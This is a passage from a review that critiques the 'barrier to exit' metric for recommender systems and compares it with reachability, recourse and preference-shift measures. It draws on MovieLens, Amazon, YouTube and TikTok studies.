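| 1 | 13 | Above 12 |
| 2 | 9 | Between the thresholds |
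| 3 | 8 | Between the thresholds |
| 4 | 6 | Between the thresholds |
| 5 | 2 | Below 3 |

Ana's barrier to exit from horror is 9 + 8 + 6 = 23. If she exits more than once in the time under study, her barrier for horror is the average over those exits.

The 2019 text can also be read another way. It requires the scores to lie between the thresholds only for periods strictly between $t_x$ and $t_y$, but its sum runs from $t_x$ to $t_y$. Taken literally, the sum includes the two months in which Ana crossed the thresholds, so her barrier is 13 + 23 + 2 = 38. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), a later study of Amazon, restates the formula without the endpoints, which gives 23.

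Whether the sum includes the endpoints matters most for people who change quickly. If Ana's score dropped from 13 to 2 in one month, the literal sum would be 15. Without the endpoints there is nothing to add up, and Rystrøm points out that such a case is not counted. The average therefore leaves out the people who left a category fastest, even though a low barrier is supposed to describe them.

### One MovieLens user

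Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the metric on one person, user 3841 in the MovieLens 1M dataset. They calculated the barrier for 16 tags, including "horror", "time travel" and "based on a book", and plotted the thresholds and raw ratings for two of them. This shows that the calculation works on real ratings. It can't show that the barrier measures effort, because it compares no recommenders and nobody could ask an anonymous user whether their tastes had changed. The tags include both "dark comedy" and "black comedy", so an average over these categories counts almost the same taste twice. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that the list of categories will differ from case to case.

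Their description of the site also doesn't fit the data well. They describe a rating scale from 0.5 to 5 and an algorithm that MovieLens has used since 2003. But the ratings in this dataset run from April 2000 to February 2003 (RecSysWiki, *MovieLens 1M Details*), and half-star ratings arrived only in 2003 (GroupLens, *MovieLens Datasets*). So User 3841 was probably responding to an earlier version of the site.

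A more serious problem is that the order of ratings on MovieLens may have little to do with changing tastes. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) examined 24,812 users who rated at least 35 films each between 2015 and 2018. About 49% entered all their ratings in one day, and more than 85% finished within five days. These people were mostly recording films they had seen over many years. They rated whatever the site listed, and their ratings on each page affected which films appeared on the next.

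Suppose Ana joins the site and rates a page of horror films, and then the list moves on to comedies. Her horror score rises and falls within an afternoon. If the periods are short enough, the formula registers an exit from horror, although her taste hasn't changed. If the periods last months, all her ratings fall into one period and the formula can't register an exit. Rakova and Chowdhury don't give the length of their periods or the window. Fan and colleagues studied a later version of MovieLens, so their percentages may not hold for the 1M data, but they cite earlier work that found similar patterns on the site.

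### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

The Amazon study appears to be the only published study to have used the metric since 2019. Rystrøm used the metric to test a claim from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argues that technology companies profit from predicting what people will do, and that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. If Amazon had followed this logic, changing one's taste in books should have become harder as its recommender developed.

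Rystrøm started with about 51 million book ratings from about 15 million users, covering 1998 to 2018. About 350,000 of these users had more than 20 ratings. Only about 51,000 of those had at least one exit that the formula could register; the article gives 50,626 in its text and 51,208 in its results table. Their ratings yielded 84,806 barriers across 330 book categories.

Rystrøm had to change the method in two ways for the Amazon data. The first was to use quarters of a year as the periods. The second was to estimate a book's relevance to a category from how often categories appear together, because the Amazon data only lists each book's categories, while MovieLens has relevance scores based on people's judgments. A book listed under "thriller" counts as highly relevant to "horror" if the two labels usually appear together.

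Rystrøm then fitted a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that gives each user and each category its own baseline:

$$\log(\text{barrier}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{years since 1998}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{ratings during the exit}) + u_{\text{user}} + v_{\text{category}} + \varepsilon$$

The estimate of $\beta_1$ is 0.018, so the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year. Over twenty years this compounds to a rise of about 43% ($1.018^{20} \approx 1.43$). Random variation is very unlikely to explain a trend this consistent across so many observations. The estimate stayed at 0.018 when Rystrøm removed eight categories that fitted the model badly. An alternative statistical model gave faster growth but fitted so poorly that Rystrøm drew no conclusions from it.

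Rystrøm takes the result as evidence that changing preferences became harder for these users, but says the study fails to provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation. One reason is that Amazon's recommender relies mainly on browsing and purchases, which the dataset doesn't contain. The sample is also unusual because it consists of people who publicly rate many books. The early years have few observations, so a handful of early users can strongly affect the slope.

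Two other possible explanations for the growth don't involve the recommender, and Rystrøm tests neither. The barrier is measured in stars, so if readers became more generous and all their ratings rose by a quarter, the category scores, the thresholds and the barrier would too. Giving each user a separate baseline can't remove such a trend, because most users contribute only one barrier, so the model mostly compares different people in different years. The range of books on sale also grew enormously over the period, and readers with more choice might move between categories more gradually. A similar study of a bookshop without personal recommendations would help separate these explanations from the algorithm's effect.

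### Moving the metric to another service

Amazon, the second test of the barrier to exit, suited the metric less well than MovieLens because the metric needs a long series of ratings in one category, which many more people have on MovieLens. Both sites use star ratings, but MovieLens members rate films to get better recommendations for themselves, while Amazon customers rate books mainly to advise other shoppers and usually have to buy the book first. The average user in Rystrøm's filtered Amazon sample had made 43 ratings, compared with about 740 for the average MovieLens user.

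Rystrøm calls this a dilemma of portability. Changing one's preferences depends on context, so a metric for it should fit the service being measured, but regulators and researchers also want to compare services, which requires the same metric everywhere. The problem would be worse on a short-video platform, where few people rate anything. An evaluator there could replace star ratings with seconds of watch time, but could not then tell whether a barrier of 400 seconds is higher than a barrier of 23 stars on another service.

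Rakova and Chowdhury name two main limitations of their metric. The list of categories changes, and it is difficult to generalise across users. They intended the metric for one individual at a time, for example to let people monitor how a system treats them. Rystrøm's model pools tens of thousands of people. Pooling is more defensible because the model includes baselines for users, but it goes beyond the metric's original purpose.

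### Whether the barrier measures effort

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) stresses that validity is always a matter of degree, and breaks it down into questions an evaluator can try to answer. Do the results look plausible? Does the formula include everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else? Do the results agree with other measures of the same concept, without picking up a different one? *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, recommends the same tests.

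The barrier to exit gives plausible results in a simple case. If Ana rates films at a steady pace, the barrier is higher when she moves away from horror slowly than when she does so quickly. Rystrøm identifies several problems beyond this case, and others follow from the formulas but appear in neither paper.

#### The recommender is missing

The most basic problem, which neither paper spells out, is that the formula includes neither the recommendations nor the model that produces them. It contains the user's ratings, the relevance of the films, and thresholds that come from those same ratings. Two services that treat Ana very differently can therefore have the same barrier, and the one that is slower to change its recommendations can even have a lower barrier. The table keeps the thresholds at 12 and 3.

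| Service | What it does once Ana tires of horror | Ana's horror scores | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops recommending horror within a month | 13, 9, 8, 6, 2 | 23 |
| B | Recommends horror for five more months | 13, 9, 8, 6, 2 | 23 |
| C | Recommends horror for a year, but Ana ignores it | 13, 4, 2 | 4 |

On service A, Ana finds her last few horror films through friends. On service C, she has to scroll past horror for a year, but the formula doesn't count that effort because she rates almost none of those films.

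Rystrøm interprets the thresholds as the behaviour that the recommender expects from the user. This is a partial defence of the metric, since most recommenders learn from past ratings and so should not predict a score far below a person's usual range. But the formula gives every recommender the same thresholds, whether it updates every minute or every year. The algorithm can affect the barrier indirectly, because recommendations influence what people rate. Only this indirect effect could make the barrier a hybrid metric, and as service C illustrates, it can go in the wrong direction.

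#### Ratings as a measure of effort

The barrier also rises with the number of ratings a user gives. Suppose Ana had the same tastes but rated twice as many films of every kind. All her category scores and thresholds would double, so she would cross the thresholds in the same months, but her barrier would be 46 instead of 23. Rystrøm therefore controlled for the number of ratings during each exit. In the fitted model, doubling that number raises the barrier by about 53%, which is more than the entire rise over twenty years. Differences in raw barriers therefore largely reflect how much people rate.

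Rating more films reflects more effort to leave only if the ratings are attempts to change the recommendations. A horror fan who rates ten horror films with pleasure isn't trying to leave, but the formula counts those ratings the same way as attempts to correct the system.

The formula also treats dislike as a weaker form of interest, a problem that neither paper mentions. A film that is fully relevant to horror adds 5 to the category score if Ana loves it and 1 if she hates it. If she gives six such films one star each in month 5 to make the system stop recommending horror, her horror score becomes 8 instead of 2, so the formula postpones her exit and her barrier rises to at least 31. A recommender that predicts star ratings would show her less horror after the same six ratings. Measuring each rating from Ana's own average would correct the problem, because one-star ratings would then lower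 the score.

#### Exits that cannot register

The same correction would help with another problem that is absent from both papers. Relevance and ratings are never negative, so neither are the category scores. But the lower threshold is the mean minus two standard deviations, so it is negative whenever the standard deviation is more than half the mean, and then no score can cross it. Suppose Ana rates films in bursts, and her horror scores for four months are 0, 0, 0 and 20. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 8.7, so the lower threshold is about −12. If her other categories look similar, she can give up horror completely without the formula registering an exit.

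Averaging the thresholds over categories excludes other exits. Suppose Ben watches a lot of drama and a little horror. His drama thresholds are 24 and 16, his horror thresholds are 6 and 2, and the averages are 15 and 9. His usual horror score of 4 is below both averages. If he stops watching horror, no exit registers, because the score was never above 15. The formula therefore mainly detects people leaving their largest categories. Comparing each score with the thresholds for its own category would avoid this, but it would also register more exits that are only noise.

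Most users have no measured barrier value. In the Amazon data, the formula could register an exit for roughly one user in 300. The missing users include those who buy without rating, seldom use the site, or have stable tastes. They also include anyone who wanted to leave a category but never managed to, or gave up and left the service. A very high real barrier would therefore tend to produce missing values instead of high ones. Rystrøm concludes that a metric for manipulation should cover the whole population.

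#### Exits without a change of preference

A seasonal change in viewing can register as an exit even when the user's tastes haven't changed. Someone who watches horror every October and romantic comedies every December may be counted as leaving both categories once a year. A reliable measurement stays the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed, and this one might not. Using longer periods, or requiring the score to stay low for a year, would reduce false exits but delay the recognition of real ones.

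It would be useful to ask people when their tastes changed and how hard it was to get suitable recommendations afterwards, and then compare their answers with their barriers. Neither paper does this, so for now a barrier of 23 means only that Ana's ratings of horror films, weighted by relevance, added up to 23 stars between two crossings.

### The defence of a first proxy

Rakova and Chowdhury anticipated part of this criticism. They present the formula as "one possible proxy" for the barrier and say they couldn't include the recommendations because MovieLens doesn't publish them. They say they aimed to describe the need for such a metric and invite other researchers to help meet it.

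This is a reasonable defence of the 2019 paper. The concept of a barrier to exit doesn't depend on the formula, and it covers something that accuracy scores and click rates miss. The defence is weaker for anyone who uses the numbers to judge a company. A crude proxy is acceptable if it usually rises and falls with what it stands for. But the example of service C shows that this one can fall when the real barrier rises, and no published evidence shows how often that happens.

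### Measures that include the recommendations

Other researchers have measured similar things with the recommender in the formula. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, published such a measure three months after Rakova and Chowdhury's paper. Let $r_u$ be the user's current ratings, $M(r_u)$ the changes the user can make to them, and $\pi(r)$ the list that the system recommends for ratings $r$. The effort needed to reach item $i$ is the cost of the cheapest change that puts it on the list:

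$$\min_{r \in M(r_u)} \text{cost}(r; r_u) \quad \text{subject to } i \in \pi(r)$$

For example, suppose Ana wants documentaries. On one service, a documentary appears once she lowers one old rating from 5 to 3 and another from 4 to 3, a total change of 3 stars. On a second service, she has to lower both to 1, a total change of 7 stars. The change required now depends on the algorithm. Its average over all the items Ana can reach is the difficulty of recourse. The share of unseen items she can reach is the amount of recourse.

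The amount of recourse matters because some items may be out of reach whatever a person does. Dean and colleagues trained matrix-factorisation models of different sizes on MovieLens ratings. They estimated that the smallest model, which described each film with 16 numbers, made only about 60% of the films available to users who had rated fewer than 100. The largest models made about 99% available. They also found that users needed less effort to reach a film when they could rate a random set of films than when they could rate only the ones the system predicted they would like best. A service that shows people only its top predictions therefore makes those predictions harder for them to change.

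This measure gives the smallest effort that would work for someone who knew exactly which ratings to change, and real users don't know that. For films the user hasn't rated, it defines effort as the distance from the rating the model predicts, so it relies on the model predicting that user's ratings correctly. It also considers only one round of recommendations.

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extend the idea to several rounds. They argue that whether users control their recommendations is a causal question, about what would happen if a user behaved differently, and that metrics based only on records of what did happen can't answer it. By this standard, the barrier to exit can't answer it either. Their measure of future reachability is the highest probability of receiving item $j$ that a user could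 achieve by choosing how to rate the next $k$ rounds of recommendations:

$$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_k} \mathbb{E}\bigl[P\bigl(a_{t+k}=j \mid do(c_t=f_1(a_t)),\dots,do(c_{t+k-1}=f_k(a_{t+k-1}))\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $a_t$ is the recommendation, $c_t$ is the feedback, and each $f$ is a rule for rating whatever appears. The symbol $do$ means that the evaluator sets the feedback instead of observing it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the recommendations that might appear along the way. If no way of rating the next five rounds could raise the former chef's chance of seeing a programme about teaching, the service would have taken that choice away.

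A companion measure applies the same question to the past. It tests whether today's recommendations would have been different if the user had given different ratings to the items they saw. This helps to distinguish a narrow feed the user caused from one the system would have produced anyway.

Greater reachability doesn't necessarily put each user in control, however, because a system that responds readily to everyone may also let other people change what a user sees. In experiments on MovieLens data, Sharma and colleagues found that matrix factorisation gave users more power over their own recommendations than a neural network that processes ratings in sequence. But it also gave them more power over each other's recommendations, which sellers or trolls could exploit.

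#### Simulated attempts to escape

These measures require an evaluator who can run the recommender with altered ratings. Outsiders can instead create artificial users and see how the recommendations respond. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), gave the same simulated people two different attitudes. In one run, a language model played users who tried to broaden their horizons. In the other, it played users who relied on the recommendations. If $D_{u,t}$ is the number of categories that the system shows explorer $u$ in round $t$, and $D'_{u,t}$ the number it shows the same user in the passive run, the bubble escape potential is

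$$\text{BEP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_u D_{u,t}}{\sum_u D'_{u,t}}$$

If the system shows explorers 12 categories on average and passive users 10, the value is 1.2. Feng and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of a severe filter bubble, their term for a feed that keeps repeating a user's existing interests. In a test on MovieLens data with 200 simulated users and eight rounds, an accurate sequential recommender scored 1.24 and random recommendations scored 1.35.

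The second figure is odd because a random recommender ignores what users do, so it should treat explorers and passive users alike and score about 1. The researchers probably also made the explorers more active, so they paged through more recommendations and saw more categories. If so, the measure partly reflects how long the simulated users kept looking. It also counts categories without checking which ones they are, so a user could see more variety and still be unable to get rid of horror.

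Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, came closer to the original question by changing a user's behaviour partway through. They recorded how two people watched short videos and trained an artificial agent to imitate each of them. On three Chinese platforms, each agent watched 400 videos in its usual way and then 400 more with its habits reversed. If it would normally have watched a video for longer than 90% of others, it now watched for a time near the bottom of its range. The researchers then compared the mix of categories that the platform recommended in the two phases, scoring the difference from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common.

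| Agent | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating person A | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Imitating person B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the videos recommended to agent A to 6.25%, and music categories replaced much of it. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, responded least to agent B. The ranking of Douyin and Kuaishou depends on the agent, which supports the idea that a barrier depends on both the user and the algorithm.

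The barrier to exit is supposed to measure the effort needed to produce a fixed change in recommendations. These scores instead measure how far the recommendations move after a fixed effort of 400 videos. Either approach could work, but the experiment had no control phase in which an agent kept its old habits for another 400 videos. Feeds change from day to day, so part of each score would probably have appeared without any change in behaviour. The agent also imitated Person B only roughly. Its predictions of watch time were wrong by 19 seconds on average, while Person B watched a video for 22 seconds on average. With two agents, the results illustrate a method but can't support a general ranking of platforms.

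### The data a better version needs

A better measure of barrier to exit would combine a real user's effort with the system's response. Most importantly, it needs a record of what the service showed the user in each period, including items the user ignored. Companies have these records, and outsiders can collect some of them with browser extensions, as the Twitter audit did. The evaluator also needs evidence from outside the ratings that the user's preferences changed, such as the user's own statement that they no longer want cookery programmes. The record should also include everything the user does to change the recommendations, such as dismissing items, searching for other subjects or editing a profile.

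With these data, the definition can follow the original question closely. Let $t_0$ be the time when the user reports the change, $t_1$ the first period in which the unwanted category falls to a share of the recommendations that the user accepts, and $e_\tau$ the number of corrective actions in period $\tau$. The barrier is then

$$B = \sum_{t_0 \le \tau < t_1} e_\tau$$

Suppose the former chef will accept up to 10% cookery and takes ten corrective actions a month. On one service, the share of cookery falls from 50% to 25% after one month and to 8% after two, so the barrier is 20 actions. On another, the share takes five months to fall below 10%, so the barrier is 50. The chef behaves the same way on both, so the difference comes from how the services respond.

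With this version, the evaluator would still have to decide whether to weight the actions differently, since a search takes more effort than a click. The evaluator should also report how many people give up before they reach $t_1$, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake of counting only successful exits. Comparing algorithms fairly would also require assigning users to them at random, since people who choose one service may differ from those who choose another.

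A service can have a low barrier to exit and still serve its users badly. If it dropped a category after one skipped programme, its barrier would be 1, but it would also drop cookery for a working chef who was just too tired to watch that evening. Evaluators would therefore also need to report the share of users whose tastes have not changed but who lose a category they still want.

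## How far a recommender changes users and how far users can steer it

The barrier to exit doesn't account for why a user's preferences changed. If the service caused the change, it deserves little credit for responding quickly. An evaluator also needs to know how far a recommender changes its users' preferences and how far users can steer its recommendations.

### Forecasting a preference shift

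In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that companies forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. In their method, a neural network estimates a user's current preferences from past records of the lists the user saw and the items they chose. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts that estimate into the probability that the user will choose each item on the next list, on the assumption that people tend to pick what they value most, with some randomness. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

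The researchers then simulate the new recommender. It offers Ana a list, the choice model simulates which item she picks, the network estimates her preferences again from the longer history, and the cycle repeats. The researchers run this simulation many times for many users to forecast how the new recommender would change their tastes.

To judge the forecast, the researchers compare it with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to do much harm. One is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. Let $u_t^{\pi}$ be the user's preferences at time $t$ under recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences under a safe shift, and $x_t^{\pi}$ the item that the user chose. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying an item's list by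 a preference list, as in matrix factorisation, gives the item's value to the user. The distance from the safe shift is then

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\bigr]$$

Suppose Ana picks a film that is 0.9 horror and 0.1 documentary. After months with the new recommender, her interests in the two genres are 0.8 and 0.2, so the film is worth 0.74 to her. Under a random recommender, her interests would have been 0.4 and 0.5, and the film would have been worth 0.41, so this choice adds 0.33 to the distance. A change of taste affects the distance only if it changes the value of the items Ana chooses. If she had also lost interest in comedy but watched no comedies, the distance would be the same.

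### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's hidden preferences. They placed the preferences on a circle and started all the users near the same point. At two other places on the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more reliably. Users also drifted towards whatever preferences their feeds made convenient, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

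One recommender was short-sighted and maximised engagement with the next choice only. Another used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the long run. Each also had a penalised version, which lost points for departing from the safe shifts. The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The totals differ slightly from the column sums because of rounding.

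| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained over a long horizon without a penalty produced the most engagement, so an ordinary engagement score would have ranked it first, but it had the lowest total. It drove users into one region of the circle, where they chose items they would previously have found worthless.

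The penalised long-horizon recommender has by far the highest total, but the researchers trained it to maximise exactly that total, with equal weight on the three columns. Its score therefore shows only that the training worked. The sole evidence that a higher total is better for anyone is the researchers' own view that the resulting shifts look more desirable. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the plain short-sighted recommender.

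Applying the distance formula to the table's figures for the penalised long-horizon recommender gives a distance from initial preferences of 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. The distance is negative because the users' tastes had changed somewhat, and the recommender kept choosing items that suited their initial tastes better than their current ones.

In a harder test, the researchers trained recommenders using only what a company would have, the learned model of users, and then scored them on the true simulated users. The penalised version again did much better, totalling 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised total at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

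The simulation shows that training a recommender for engagement can shift users' preferences when shifting them increases engagement. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately built an environment where that condition holds, and they acknowledge that it may not hold in real services.

### Whether the safe shifts are safe

Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how a person's tastes would develop if that person could survey the whole catalogue and fully control the process. The random recommender is a stand-in for those conditions. Random lists remove the recommender's aims, but they are not neutral, because they reflect what is in the catalogue. If 60% of a service's films are thrillers because the rights were cheap, Ana's "natural" preferences would form on a feed that is 60% thrillers.

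Unchanged preferences are no better as an ideal. The 2022 paper calls this baseline very crude and does not aim for a system that tries to keep people as they are. Someone who joins a film club, for example, usually hopes their tastes will change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem more generally. A person can be in several states of mind and rates the same action differently in each, and the system's actions can move the person between them. In the main example, Bob would rate a feed of conspiracy videos at −100, but once the videos have made him a believer, he rates them at +100. Over three rounds his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him.

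Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, under the same rule the system should keep him one, and win him back if he changes his mind. Serving a person's initial preferences can even turn the person against them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet, and he then hates it.

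The study compares eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count, and finds a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| The person at the start | Locks in old preferences, even if the later self is miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on any improvement beyond that, and can still reward influence |
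| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person now, with later rounds ignored | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person | Often permits only doing nothing |

The fourth rule is close to the natural preference shift of 2022, so the later study also criticises the earlier one's baseline. The last rule is the most cautious. It accepts a recommender $\pi$ only if every possible version of the person, written $\theta$, would expect to do at least as well with it as without it:

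$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{none}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Suppose that without the service, a horror-loving Ana and a documentary-loving Ana would each get a utility of 3. A mixed feed that gives them 6 and 4 passes, but a horror feed that gives them 9 and 1 fails because the second Ana would be better off without the service, however much the first enjoys it. If the two versions of Ana disagreed about everything, no feed would pass.

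Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out that the same mathematics can describe a different case. If the videos were about education, Bob might find the first few tedious and later be glad he watched them. The numbers could be identical, but most people would welcome this influence and object to the other. A measure of preference shift can therefore only flag a change for someone to examine.

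### Experiments with real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Large field experiments mostly record users' behaviour. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one at the furniture shop Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw the usual recommendations and 5% saw popular products instead. The usual recommendations led to more searches and clicks and made purchases more likely. Other studies in the survey followed four random groups of Spotify users for six weeks and measured how personalised recommendations affected podcast listening among about 900,000 subscribers in seventeen countries.

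Such experiments show that recommenders change what people do while using them. But a customer may buy more lamps because they are easier to find, without liking lamps any better. To detect a change of taste, researchers could give both groups the same plain menu of films after the experiment. If 45% of recommender users chose a horror film, compared with 35% of those who had seen random films, the 10-point gap would be evidence of a shift that outlasts the recommendations. This test would still use the random feed as a baseline, so the doubts about what that feed represents would remain.

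### Which items a user can reach

Users' influence on a recommender is easier to measure than its influence on them, because recommendations are visible. *SteerEval* (2026) defines steerability as the user's ability to control how the system behaves. Ideally, users understand how to make a change, the system supports the changes they want, and steering takes little effort.

Reachability is a minimum requirement for steering a recommender. An item is reachable if a user could bring it into their recommendations by changing their own ratings. Dean and colleagues' measure of the effort involved is an alternative to the barrier to exit. They also worked out why some items are unreachable under matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. Suppose a small service uses two numbers for each and recommends only the film with the highest score. Ana's numbers are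 now (1, 0.5), and some new ratings would change them to (0.5, 1).

| Film | Its numbers | Score now | Score after the new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slasher | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Nature documentary | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Documentary about horror films | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Family drama | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The service recommends the slasher now and would recommend the nature documentary after the new ratings, so both are reachable. The documentary about horror films isn't, whatever Ana does. Its numbers are a weighted average of the other three films' numbers, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Even if Ana's numbers were (1, 1), which ought to suit this film perfectly, it would score 1.6, while the slasher and the nature documentary would each score 2.

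In geometric terms, a film can come first only if it is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the films. Longer lists help, since even a list of two films would show Ana the documentary about horror. Describing each film with more numbers also helps, because fewer films then lie inside the shape. This explains why the smallest MovieLens model in Dean and colleagues' audit made far fewer films available than the largest ones. The unavailable films had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest. If a service never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings, which may keep them unavailable.

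Larger models are harder for new users to steer. To steer recommendations freely, a user needs to have given about as many varied ratings as the model has numbers per film. When users could react to only five new films, the smaller models let them reach more of the catalogue.

#### Chances instead of certainties

Many recommenders choose partly at random, so an item can be unlikely without being impossible. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, measure the highest probability of receiving item $i$ that user $u$ could achieve through any permitted set of ratings $a$. Dividing it by the probability $\rho_0$ without any deliberate steering gives the lift:

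$$\rho^{*}(u,i) = \max_{a} P(i \mid a), \qquad \lambda^{*}(u,i) = \frac{\rho^{*}(u,i)}{\rho_0(u,i)}$$

If Ana has a 0.1% chance of seeing a film by default and could raise it to 5% through her ratings, the lift is 50. A completely random recommender has a lift of 1, because her ratings make no difference. Randomness therefore gives people access to more items without giving them control.

In an audit of a MovieLens dataset, Curmei and colleagues found that a neighbour-based recommender gave users less influence over their recommendations, on average, than matrix factorisation did. Users of the neighbour-based recommender had the most influence when they changed old ratings. Rating the films it suggested next had very little effect, because those films were all close to one another. It also favoured films with high average ratings. Even if every user did whatever would most help a film get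 recommended, the rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being recommended would be 0.94, so users could do almost nothing about this bias. With matrix factorisation, the same behaviour would lower the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57.

Curmei and colleagues prove that a company can make every film reachable without making its predictions worse. They give each film one extra number, chosen so that all the films' lists of numbers have the same geometric length, and set the matching number for each user to zero. The zeros leave every prediction unchanged, and the equal lengths make every film a corner. In the example, the documentary about horror films gets an extra 1.65 and the family drama gets 2. If Ana's numbers became (0.8, 0.8, 1.65), the documentary would score 4.0, ahead of the drama at 3.3.

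The proof matters less in practice than it seems to. It assumes that users can give any number as a rating, not just one to five stars, and that they rate enough suitably varied films. It also preserves only the existing predictions. The extra number doesn't represent any taste, so the predictions may no longer be accurate after Ana uses that number to steer.

#### Steering with words

Few people would work out which old ratings to change in order to see a particular film. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users write a request instead, such as films with the mood of *Her* but not about AI. The system adds a term for the request $r$ to its ordinary score:

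$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r)$$

Here $v$ estimates how well the item satisfies the request and $w$ sets how much the request counts. A large language model would be too slow to judge every item, so the researchers had one judge 220,000 simulated examples and trained a faster model to imitate it.

One test of reachability measured how closely the top ten of one randomly chosen MovieLens user could be made to resemble another's. Filters for genre and decade removed much of the difference between the lists. Written requests reduced the remaining difference by a further 30% for users who were already similar and by up to 45% for users who were very different. A language model wrote these requests with access to the target list, which is a great advantage over a person with a vague idea of what they want.

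The team therefore also gave 19 users of the film site Letterboxd eight minutes with the filters alone and eight with both filters and requests. On a seven-point scale, adding requests raised the average rating for control from 4.4 to 5.4 and for satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films that people had already watched fell from 15% to 5%. Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were film enthusiasts, and the study doesn't show whether anyone would keep writing requests after the first week.

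### Audits of the "not interested" button

Most services give users buttons rather than a way to write requests. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* gives the results from more than 567 million recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

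YouTube objected that the audit "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). Clicks can indeed be hard to interpret, since someone who dislikes one cooking video may object to the presenter and still want cooking videos. But "not interested" is hard to read as anything except a request for fewer such videos, and it had the smallest effect.

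#### Identical accounts on TikTok

A sock-puppet audit uses accounts run by scripted software instead of volunteers. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran one on TikTok's mobile app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They first simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by having accounts search for the topic, watch 25 of the results and then watch every video on the topic among the next 200 in the feed. The topic soon made up between 38% and 44.5% of the feed. For accounts without that history, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

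The researchers then cloned accounts by recording the data that the app had sent to TikTok about an account's viewing and replaying it from new accounts, so that several accounts had the same history. When the clones then behaved differently, any difference between their feeds beyond chance had to come from that behaviour. *PersonaAct* had no such clones to compare with its agents, which reversed their viewing habits halfway through.

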